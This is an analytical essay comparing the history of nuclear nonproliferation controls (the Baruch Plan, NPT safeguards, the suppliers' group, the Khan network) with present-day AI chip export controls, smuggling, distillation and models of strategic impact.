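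In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto, and it required the United States to give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first and rejected the plan. Better drafting would probably not have saved it. Robichaud argues in Asterisk that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a shared danger, and quotes Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, who was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely.

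### Safeguards and the NPT bargain

American policy then made nuclear technology easier to get. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States shared civilian nuclear facilities with other countries to win influence. Many states planned or built enrichment and reprocessing plants, and from the 1950s a dozen seriously considered or pursued nuclear weapons.

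By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1968 they concluded the NPT. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, with help in developing it, and the nuclear-armed members promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The right to peaceful technology can include enrichment and reprocessing, so the treaty left these dangerous steps under national control and relied on inspection, the combination that Lilienthal's group had considered hopeless.

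Under safeguards, each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then check the declarations by counting and weighing items, measuring radiation and taking samples for laboratory analysis. They also seal stored material and install cameras so they don't have to measure everything again on the next visit.

Inspectors need to detect the loss of a significant quantity of material in time for other states to react, so how often they visit depends on how quickly the material could be made into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Moore estimates that lowering the significant quantity for plutonium from 8 to 4 kilograms would require inspections about twice as often,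 but the IAEA is chronically short of money.

For its first two decades, the safeguards system concentrated on sites that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a large secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and lets it visit undeclared sites. Baker finds no known major failure where the protocol applies, whereas the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. But the protocol is voluntary, and Robichaud counts about 140 states that have it in force. Safeguards are also most limited in states that have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that they apply only to particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only to selected facilities in the five nuclear-armed members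 of the NPT.

### The suppliers' group

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Exporting states had been competing for reactor sales, and the test showed them that buyers could use reactors to produce material for nuclear explosives. That year they agreed on a "trigger list" of items they would export only under IAEA safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group then added guidelines on sensitive exports, and members wrote the rules into their own laws.

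Cancelled sales show this effect most clearly. In the mid-1970s France signed contracts to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, then abandoned both contracts under American pressure. The two countries lost access to the plants because their supplier withdrew, even though the chemistry of reprocessing was as well known as before.

Exporters tightened the rules again after the discoveries in Iraq, and once more after those about A. Q. Khan, as Montgomery recounts in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*.

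### Forecasts and outcomes

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He was relying on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight states that might acquire them within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. By 1973 only China and Israel had done so. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them. Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany never built any.

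Officials were still pessimistic after the Indian test, when the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Since then only South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

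McNamara's list was half right about which states would build the bomb. The larger error was assuming that most states would build one once they could.

### The Khan network and North Korea

The best-known failure of control began in the 1970s, when the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment company. Pakistan used them to produce uranium for bombs, and Khan later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

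Montgomery argues that the network helped its customers less than most accounts suggest. Urenco had already abandoned the design, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also lacked tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and can't fully write down. The Pakistani centrifuge took about six years to develop, while countries that designed a simpler machine for themselves took two years on average. Because all the buyers used the same parts, their purchases also exposed them. American and British intelligence penetrated the network, tracked a cargo from the factory, and in 2003 had the ship carrying it, the BBC China, stopped on its way to Libya. Libya then gave up its programme.

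A faulty centrifuge design slowed the programmes in Pakistan and Iran but didn't stop them. Pakistan got the bomb, and according to Holdren, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges before the American strikes of June 2025. Montgomery therefore seems too generous in calling the spread of centrifuges a success for nonproliferation on balance.

North Korea's first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help with uranium enrichment did not speed up its first bomb, although it probably allowed the country to build more later. North Korea shows why controls have to cover both plutonium and enriched uranium, since it could make a bomb without the uranium technology that Khan's network was selling.

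Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, is much less optimistic about the technical barrier. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concludes from the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, he counted 14 countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp thinks the barrier was real in the 1950s and disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s, as ordinary manufacturing caught up. He adds that secret centrifuge plants are enormously difficult to detect.

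Kemp and Montgomery disagree less than it appears. Kemp himself made the estimate that compares six years with two, and Montgomery cites it. The customers who struggled were trying to copy a complicated foreign machine with bought parts, and export controls work best against such buyers. These controls do little against a competent state that designs something simple and makes it at home. Kemp told MIT News in *3 Questions* that the remaining difficulty is running a research programme at all, which Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed to do.

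If Kemp is right, fissile material is still hard to copy, but the machines that make it are not, and few states produce it largely because most have not tried.

### How much was due to control of the material?

Many states could have made the material but still have no bomb. Looking at them helps separate the causes, since a lack of material can't be what stopped them. Kemp names Italy and Sweden among the countries that developed centrifuges and went no further. He thinks most such states are content to have the option and value good relations with the United States and other opponents of proliferation more than a weapon. Montgomery suggests that early programmes in Japan, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany produced no weapons because those states lacked a clear motive, though he concedes that motivation is hard to study.

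Alliances partly explain why more states did not seek nuclear weapons. After 1974 the United States renewed its promises to protect allies in Europe and Asia that did without them, and the Soviet Union suppressed any nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact.

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) found that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons or, among states that did pursue them, to succeed. An energy programme makes a bomb technically easier, but Miller argues that it also attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, and makes sanctions more costly. Few states have ever tried to build a bomb, so a statistical test could easily miss a modest effect. Other studies that Miller cites did find more proliferation among states that had received sensitive nuclear assistance. The two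 findings are compatible, because help with enrichment or reprocessing gives a state a way to separate fissile material, which a power reactor alone does not.

The states most determined to get the bomb mostly succeeded. Pakistan and North Korea both eventually got it, and Pakistan's Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had said his people would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary. Iraq, Libya and Syria failed for mixed reasons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, sanctions hurt Iraq, and the Iraqi and Libyan programmes were poorly run.

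Coercion of this kind depends on control of the material more than it seems to. Israel could bomb a reactor because making plutonium for a bomb requires one, and reactors are large and take years to build. If states could make a bomb in a few weeks from ordinary supplies, their opponents would have no target to strike and no time to negotiate. Terrorist groups can't be offered alliances and sanctions have little effect on them, yet none is known to have built a nuclear weapon, most likely because fissile material is hard to get.

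Lack of demand probably explains the small number of nuclear-armed states more than control of the material does. Control mainly gave other governments time to respond, and it probably matters most for groups without a state's resources.

### Excludability that governments built

Access to fissile material has changed several times since 1946, even though the physics of uranium has stayed the same. The Atoms for Peace program widened access, supplier countries narrowed it after 1974, and inspectors gained the right to look for secret plants only in the 1990s. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted building atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Anyone assessing nuclear technology that year might reasonably have concluded that nobody could control it.

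When Horowitz and Kahn contrast the excludability of fissile material with that of AI, they are partly comparing half a century of inspections and export rules with a few years of chip controls. A new technology may look impossible to control only because nobody has tried very hard yet.

Export rules and inspections relied on physical properties of fissile material that policy could not have created. They would have achieved little if nuclear weapons could have been made from clay. For any other input, the six questions are worth answering twice, once for current conditions and once for conditions if the main producers agreed to cooperate.

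## Second question for AI: can chips, models and know-how be controlled?

A government that restricts AI may want to keep the most capable models in a few hands for a time, or to permanently stop a capability from spreading. Controls on fissile material were meant to permanently stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but often only delayed it. For AI, the evidence from 2026 gives reasonable support for the idea that controls can delay the spread, but very little for the idea that they can stop it.

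### Seven inputs

An AI developer needs chips, chipmaking machines, power, data centres, data, algorithms and skilled people. A trained model's weights also count as an input, since anyone who has them can skip the training.

| Input | Who can withhold it now | How hard it is to copy | Main ways round a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A few designers and manufacturers | Very hard | Smuggling, renting abroad, home-made chips |
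| Chip-making machines | One company, for the most advanced type | Extremely hard | Older machines, domestic development |
| Power and data centres | Each government, on its own territory | Easy for a rich state | Building at home or in a third country |
| Data | Owners of private collections | Trivial | Public text, machine-generated data |
| Algorithms | Companies that keep them secret | Easy once known | Publication, staff who change jobs, rediscovery |
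| Skilled people | Employers, to a degree | Takes years of training | Recruitment, education |
| Finished weights | The developer, until release or theft | Trivial | Theft, open release, training on the model's outputs |

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes data, algorithms and trained models as non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves them just as available to everyone else. For example, Google researchers developed the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with about the usual amount of data and computing power for the time. They published the design in 2017, and every later developer got it for free. A company can keep its newer methods secret, but rivals hire its staff and sometimes discover the same methods on their own.

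Skilled people are scarcer than data, but a treaty could hardly forbid engineers to change employers, and engineers can teach others. Power and data centres are also hard to deny to a large country, because no outsider can withhold its electricity. They are more useful for detection, since thousands of chips in one place draw a great deal of power.

Chip-making machines are probably the easiest input to keep from other countries. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Chinese factories use older machines, which leads to higher costs and more defective chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but that it had not yet made a working chip. Lithography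 machines are much harder to copy than centrifuges, which Kemp thinks nearly any state could build. But controls on machines take years to have an effect, and they don't restrict chips that already exist.

### The case for chips

Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is the best place to intervene because chips have four properties. Governments can detect large-scale training, which often needs thousands of specialised chips in one data centre. They can deny people access to chips, which are physical objects. They can easily measure computing power. Finally, a handful of companies control several steps of production. Horowitz and Kahn name the main ones in AI Frontiers: Nvidia in design, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in manufacturing, and ASML in the machines TSMC depends on.

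Sastry and colleagues also anticipated much of the trouble that followed, warning that better algorithms and hardware would weaken limits on compute, that small specialised models might be dangerous, and that controls would encourage smuggling and rival supply chains. They admitted that their focus on deep learning, the compute-intensive approach behind current AI, biased their analysis towards compute.

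Horowitz and Kahn reach a more pessimistic conclusion from much the same facts. They cite smuggling, Chinese competition and better algorithms, and add that trained models are software, which companies want to distribute widely to make money. They accept that controls provide "a window of time before competitors catch up". They wrote in June 2025, and there is now enough evidence to estimate how long that window is.

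### What American export rules cover

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and has changed its policy several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. Later that year President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation.

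A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register set conditions for these sales. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received, and buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users. The US government approved ten Chinese companies.

Beijing then blocked many of the chips that Washington had agreed to release. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first Chinese approvals, for ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American allowance was thought to be as many as 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reports in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had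 sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the previous quarter, but on 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

So for this chip, the buyers' government had become a bigger obstacle than the sellers' government. The Chinese government wants to reduce its dependence on American technology even though Chinese companies are short of computing power. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this kind of response, arguing that export controls give their target a reason to develop substitutes.

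Rented chips were a separate gap in the American rules. In May, guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed that a Chinese-owned company needed a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world. But a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips over the internet from a foreign owner.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, is meant to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. The licence requirement for data centres does not apply to commercial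 recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media. The same chips can train a language model, so applying the exemption requires knowing what the customer runs on them.

The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H200s. Linked data centres count together towards the threshold.

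The November rule also removed the export classification for model weights, which BIS had never enforced. The United States has thus settled on controlling hardware.

### How many chips get through

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That many chips would provide as much computing power as one or two of the largest AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

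Customs data are also consistent with smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade figures can differ for innocent reasons, but this gap is very large. If the missing $3.2 billion was all spent on AI servers, at about $34,000 per chip, it would account for roughly 95,000 chips.

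*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely routes for restricted Nvidia chips, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

The best-documented importer is Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Megaspeed rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of the chips, but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities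 to its trade blacklist.

In a separate criminal case, a firm in Bangkok reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers. Grunewald points out that these would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Cases like this support the claim that large numbers of chips are detectable, but they also show that detection can come late. In most of the cases Grunewald describes, a little-known company ordered far more chips than its business seemed to need and received them anyway.

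Grunewald concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably provide almost half of China's AI computing power. The estimate relies partly on anonymous sources, but a separate projection is consistent with it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) projects that strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, together with an end to H200 licences, would raise the 2027 ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms from six to twelve. This implies that the three channels would supply about half of the computing power Chinese firms would have in 2027 without these measures.

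Smuggling on this scale makes it implausible that export controls could permanently deny advanced chips to a large and determined state, but it is weaker evidence against temporary control. Much of the leakage came through rentals that were generally legal until November, and nobody yet knows how well the new rule will work. Even with the leakage, Rhodium estimates that American computing power is several times China's.

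### Chinese-made chips

Huawei's best available chip at the start of 2026, the Ascend 910C, has about 60 percent of the performance of Nvidia's H100, which was announced in 2022. That figure overstates what Chinese manufacturers can make, because Taiwan's TSMC is widely believed to have made the chip's processors in breach of American controls. Huawei plans to release a chip close to Nvidia's H200 at the end of 2027, about four years after Nvidia announced the H200.

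Quantity is less of a problem. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, averaged several estimates of Huawei's output for 2026 and got the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. That is more than the average number of chips per year in the smuggling estimate for 2024 and 2025.

Rhodium finds that Chinese chip output will matter most by the end of the decade. Under strict American controls, the gap in computing power in 2030 is seventeenfold if Chinese production grows slowly and fivefold if it grows quickly. If Washington instead lets Chinese firms rent from American cloud companies, the gap peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and falls to fivefold or threefold by 2030. Strict controls preserve a larger American lead in every case, but they can't guarantee that it lasts. Rhodium thinks Washington will probably settle between the two policies.

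Horowitz and Kahn seem right that the dominance of a few firms is temporary. But China's chip manufacturing is improving more slowly than its AI models, and the gap could easily last into the 2030s.

### How many chips does a capability need?

The number of chips needed for a training run is

chips = total operations / (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run actually achieves. Take a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations that lasts 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, on chips that perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 40 percent utilisation:

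10<sup>26</sup> / (10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000 chips

That speed is close to the H200's. The hardware would cost about $1.1 billion at Megaspeed's average price of about $34,000 per chip, including servers. It would draw about 45 megawatts, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling.

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third each year, then after three years a developer would need 1/27 as many operations, and therefore about 1,200 chips. These would cost about $40 million and draw less than 2 megawatts. Many companies and all but the poorest governments could afford a cluster of that size, and it would be much harder to notice.

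The assumption of a threefold improvement comes from research on language models up to 2023. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The table below shows results for that range, then for different chips or run sizes with the threefold improvement held fixed. The B200 is an Nvidia chip from the Blackwell generation, which followed Hopper. It performs about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second.

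| Assumptions | Chips at the start | Chips after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 32,000 | 1,200 |
| Compute needed halves every 14 months | 32,000 | 5,400 |
| Compute needed halves every 5 months | 32,000 | 220 |
| Nvidia B200 chips | 14,000 | 530 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C chips | 54,000 | 2,000 |
| Run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations on B200 chips | 143,000 | 5,300 |

The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more than the brand of chip. Across Epoch's range for that rate, the answer after three years varies by a factor of about 25, while replacing B200s with Huawei's chips changes it by a factor of less than four. Using worse chips costs more and requires larger clusters, but a state that can get enough of them can still do the run. The 390,000 H200 equivalents that Huawei might make in 2026 would be enough for about twelve runs of the original size at once, if the chips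 could be connected well and Chinese companies used them for nothing else.

Small developers may benefit less than the threefold figure suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations and found that many of the largest gains depend on scale. Switching to the transformer, for example, saves a much larger share of the compute in a big training run than in a small one. The number of chips needed for a given capability may therefore fall more slowly once training runs become small.

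The calculation also assumes a fixed capability, but leading models keep improving. Epoch AI found that the compute used to train them grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. If that continued for three years, training a leading model would take 64 to 125 times as much compute as at the start. Staying at the frontier would become more expensive each year, even as any given level of capability became cheaper to reach. Chip controls can therefore affect who leads for some time after they stop limiting who can match older models.

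A fixed threshold quickly becomes out of date. By the same arithmetic, the 760 H200s that a data centre can rent to Chinese companies under the November rule could perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days, about one forty-second of the run in the example. With a threefold improvement each year, a cluster of this size could match the example's capability in about three and a half years. Sastry and colleagues recommended that governments periodically revisit which computing technologies they control, partly because of this kind of change.

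### Open weights and distillation

If efficiency triples every year and a country has one seventh of its rival's computing power, it should need about 21 months to match any given model. But AISI estimates that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks in July 2026.

Part of the difference comes from comparing whole countries. No company uses all of its country's chips for a single training run, and American companies use many of theirs to serve customers. Followers also need fewer experiments, because the leaders have already shown what works.

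Another explanation is distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can do this without access to the strong model's weights.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear test of the method in January 2025. It took an open-weight model with 32 billion weights and trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model by large-scale trial and error, it solved only 47 percent. Training on the stronger model's answers therefore helped more than a large amount of extra computation. However, DeepSeek was copying its own model and had full access to its reasoning, which companies often hide from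 rivals.

Companies also appear to distil models without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so it is hard to tell copying from ordinary use. How much the exchanges improved the three companies' models is unknown.

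Distillation is a way to catch up, since someone else first has to build a better model and let others use it. Chip controls don't stop a foreign company from buying that model's answers. The developer could prevent distillation by restricting the model to itself or a few trusted customers, but it would lose most of the revenue that pays for the next model. Horowitz and Kahn's point about commercial incentives is strongest here.

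Even so, chip controls remain useful after a model has spread, because running a million copies at once takes a great deal of hardware. The controls may keep limiting how heavily a state can use AI after they stop limiting which models it has. They offer hardly any protection against someone who needs only one copy.

This short and shrinking lag is strong evidence that controls can't permanently stop a capability from spreading. Whether it supports temporary control depends on how long the lag would have been without controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits the American chip controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. That is plausible, given how short of chips Chinese companies are, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

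### China's draft controls

China is considering controls of its own. On 16 October 2026 it published a draft list of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. Of the draft's 40 additions, 23 concern AI, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. It also lists methods for designing AI chips with stacked components.

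The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. It does not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so Chinese companies could keep selling their models' answers to foreigners. Foreign developers could then distil those models, as Chinese companies allegedly distil American ones.

The controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared, but the final rules had not been issued when public consultation closed on 15 November.

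These exemptions make sense if the aim is to delay others, since a government gains nothing by banning exports of a file that anyone can download. The draft could keep a new Chinese model or method in China for a while if officials acted before its release. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If they did so, the open-weight lag could grow quickly, because China produces most of the best open-weight models. That would show that the lag was short in 2026 partly because a few companies and one government chose to allow it.

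### If the main producers cooperated

Through American chip controls, one group of states is trying to deny chips to another, which resists. China is the largest destination for smuggled chips, but under an agreement with the United States it would have its own reasons to stop the trade. The two governments and their partners would also control nearly all production of advanced chips. No terrorist group could make such chips, and very few other states could do so within a decade. New chips might then be at least as easy to keep from others as fissile material.

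Chips already sold would be harder to control. There are millions of them, many in private hands, and they keep working for years. The parties to an agreement could wait for old chips to wear out, but algorithmic progress would make the remaining ones more useful each year.

Cooperation between the US and China would help least with what is already public. The two governments could jointly decide who gets the chips for the next generation of frontier models, and could perhaps persuade their companies to stop publishing weights, but copies of models whose weights are already published, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would still be on hard drives around the world.

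## Third question: does strategic impact come in a step or by degrees?

Chip controls can probably keep a rival's AI months or a few years behind. The importance of that delay depends on how AI's strategic value grows. If it grows gradually, a rival a year behind is somewhat weaker for a year. If most of it arrives at once, the first to reach that point might use the year to stop everyone else from reaching it.

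### Two curves

Imagine a graph with capability along the bottom and strategic value up the side. Capability could be a number of warheads or the performance of an AI model. Strategic value is how much the capability helps a state get what it wants from other states, including being left alone.

With binary impact, the curve is a step:

value = 0 below the threshold, and S at or above it

With graded impact, it is a slope. One simple version adds the same amount for every doubling:

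value = k × log₂(capability / starting capability)

S is the height of the step and k is the value of one doubling. Real technologies usually mix the two patterns, as when impact rises gradually except for one very steep stretch.

Readers can easily confuse this graph with one that plots capability against time. A new model may be far better than anyone expected and still add only a little strategic value, while slow and predictable progress may take a technology past a threshold where its strategic value suddenly rises.

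### How the shape affects cheating

Suppose a state has agreed to a limit and is thinking of secretly breaking it. If nobody notices, it gains G. If inspectors catch it, other governments step in before it can benefit and impose a penalty, L. With a chance of detection p, the expected return from cheating is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

so cheating stops paying when

p > G / (G + L)

The values in the table are invented, but they show how much the shape matters. The step is worth 100 and each doubling on the slope is worth 10, so a secret excess of 10 percent on the slope gains 10 × log₂(1.1), or about 1.4.

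| Violation | Gain | Detection needed, penalty of 20 | Detection needed, penalty of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the step | 100 | 83% | 50% |
| 10 percent excess on the slope | 1.4 | 6% | 1.4% |
| Twice the limit on the slope | 10 | 33% | 9% |
| Eight times the limit on the slope | 30 | 60% | 23% |

When impact rises by degrees like this, a cheater would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the permitted amount, to gain as much as from the step, and that would be very hard to hide.

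The formula holds only if detection comes in time. If the cheater keeps its gain even after being caught, cheating is deterred only when p is greater than G / L. With a penalty of 20, a 7 percent chance of detection is still enough to deter the 10 percent excess, but even certain detection would not deter a state from taking a step worth 100. An agreement about a slope can therefore survive late detection, but one about a step needs inspectors who can raise the alarm before the violator has finished. That is why the IAEA bases how often it inspects on how quickly the material could be made into a bomb.

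When strategic impact comes in a step, negotiators can easily see where to draw the line. A state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't. When impact comes by degrees, any limit is somewhat arbitrary. The United States and Russia could have settled on 1,600 deployed warheads instead of 1,550, and either side could later ask to reopen the number. Small violations also add up, since a state that starts at the limit and expands its capability by 10 percent a year will have nearly doubled it after seven years.

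In AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn treat AI's graded impact as a reason to expect nuclear-style controls to fail. The arithmetic only partly supports this, because graded impact makes a limit harder to define but also makes small violations less tempting.

### Is the impact of nuclear weapons binary?

There is good evidence that a state's first nuclear weapon changes how other states treat it. Horowitz and Kahn point to the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, which show how far governments will go to stop a state from getting its first weapon. North Korea already has nuclear weapons, and Dialogue Initiatives' *How the 12-day Conflict Could Unleash a New Nuclear Disorder* argues that its arsenal makes it essentially immune to preventive attack, despite decades of threats.

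Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear-armed states depends less on who is stronger than on who cares more and will run a higher risk of nuclear war. He puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't press Russia very hard on anything Russia considers vital.

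But the step is smaller than it looks, because a bomb seems to protect a state from conquest much better than it helps the state achieve other goals. Inkstick's *Why Didn't US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate* argues that nuclear threats are most credible when a state believes its own survival is at stake. Russia's nuclear threats did not make Ukraine surrender or stop NATO members from arming it. Israel's nuclear arsenal did not stop Iran from firing hundreds of missiles and drones at it in 2024.

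The superpowers also behaved as though a great deal of value remained after the first bomb. At its peak the United States had more than 30,000 warheads and the Soviet Union around 40,000, and both spent heavily on accuracy. A standard formula shows why accuracy mattered to planners:

chance of destroying a missile silo = 1 − 0.5^((R / CEP)²)

R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. Circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of the circle within which half of the warheads land. Suppose R is 300 metres and an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos.

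| CEP | Chance that one warhead destroys its silo | Silos that survive two warheads each |
|---|---|---|
| 600 metres | 16% | 707 |
| 300 metres | 50% | 250 |
| 150 metres | 94% | 4 |

Two improvements in accuracy turn a pointless attack into one that destroys nearly every silo. A government that kept all its missiles in silos would therefore have good reason to worry about its opponent's guidance systems, even if it had a thousand missiles.

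That is why nuclear powers don't keep everything in silos. They need a secure second strike, meaning enough weapons that would survive an attack to retaliate with devastating force. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy, called it the cornerstone of deterrence. Submarines are the best way to get it. Winter-Levy said that if even one escapes, the attacker probably loses any meaningful notion of victory.

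Strategic impact therefore jumps with the first nuclear weapon, rises further until the force can survive an attack, and then grows little as more warheads are added. Strategists dispute how little it grows at that last stage, but American and Soviet negotiators were bargaining over arsenals of that size. Exceeding New START's limit by 10 percent would have meant 155 extra warheads, which would hardly have changed either side's ability to retaliate. In a state with no nuclear weapons, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 could change a great deal. Strategic impact is therefore close to binary for the problem the NPT deals with, but not for the one New START dealt with.

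### Latency and the case of Iran

Latency is the ability to build a weapon soon without yet having built one. In 2015 Iran obtained relief from sanctions in return for limits on its enrichment, so its latency clearly had some bargaining value. Nuclear impact is therefore not strictly binary, because if it were, latency would be worth nothing until the bomb existed.

It did not make Iran safe. In July 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Iran probably needed only one or two weeks to produce enough material for a bomb. By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. That month Israel and the United States destroyed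 or badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants in a 12-day campaign. On 28 February 2026 they attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, concludes that Iran's capability failed to deter major conventional attacks, and that between 2023 and 2025 more nuclear capability coincided with less security. Mann-Benn (2026), in *Deterrence Without the Bomb?*, thinks Iran's fatal mistake was to linger at the threshold, which invited its enemies to strike first. If they are right, strategic value falls just before the step up to a bomb, which gives states far from a bomb a reason to stay where they are and states close to one a reason to hurry.

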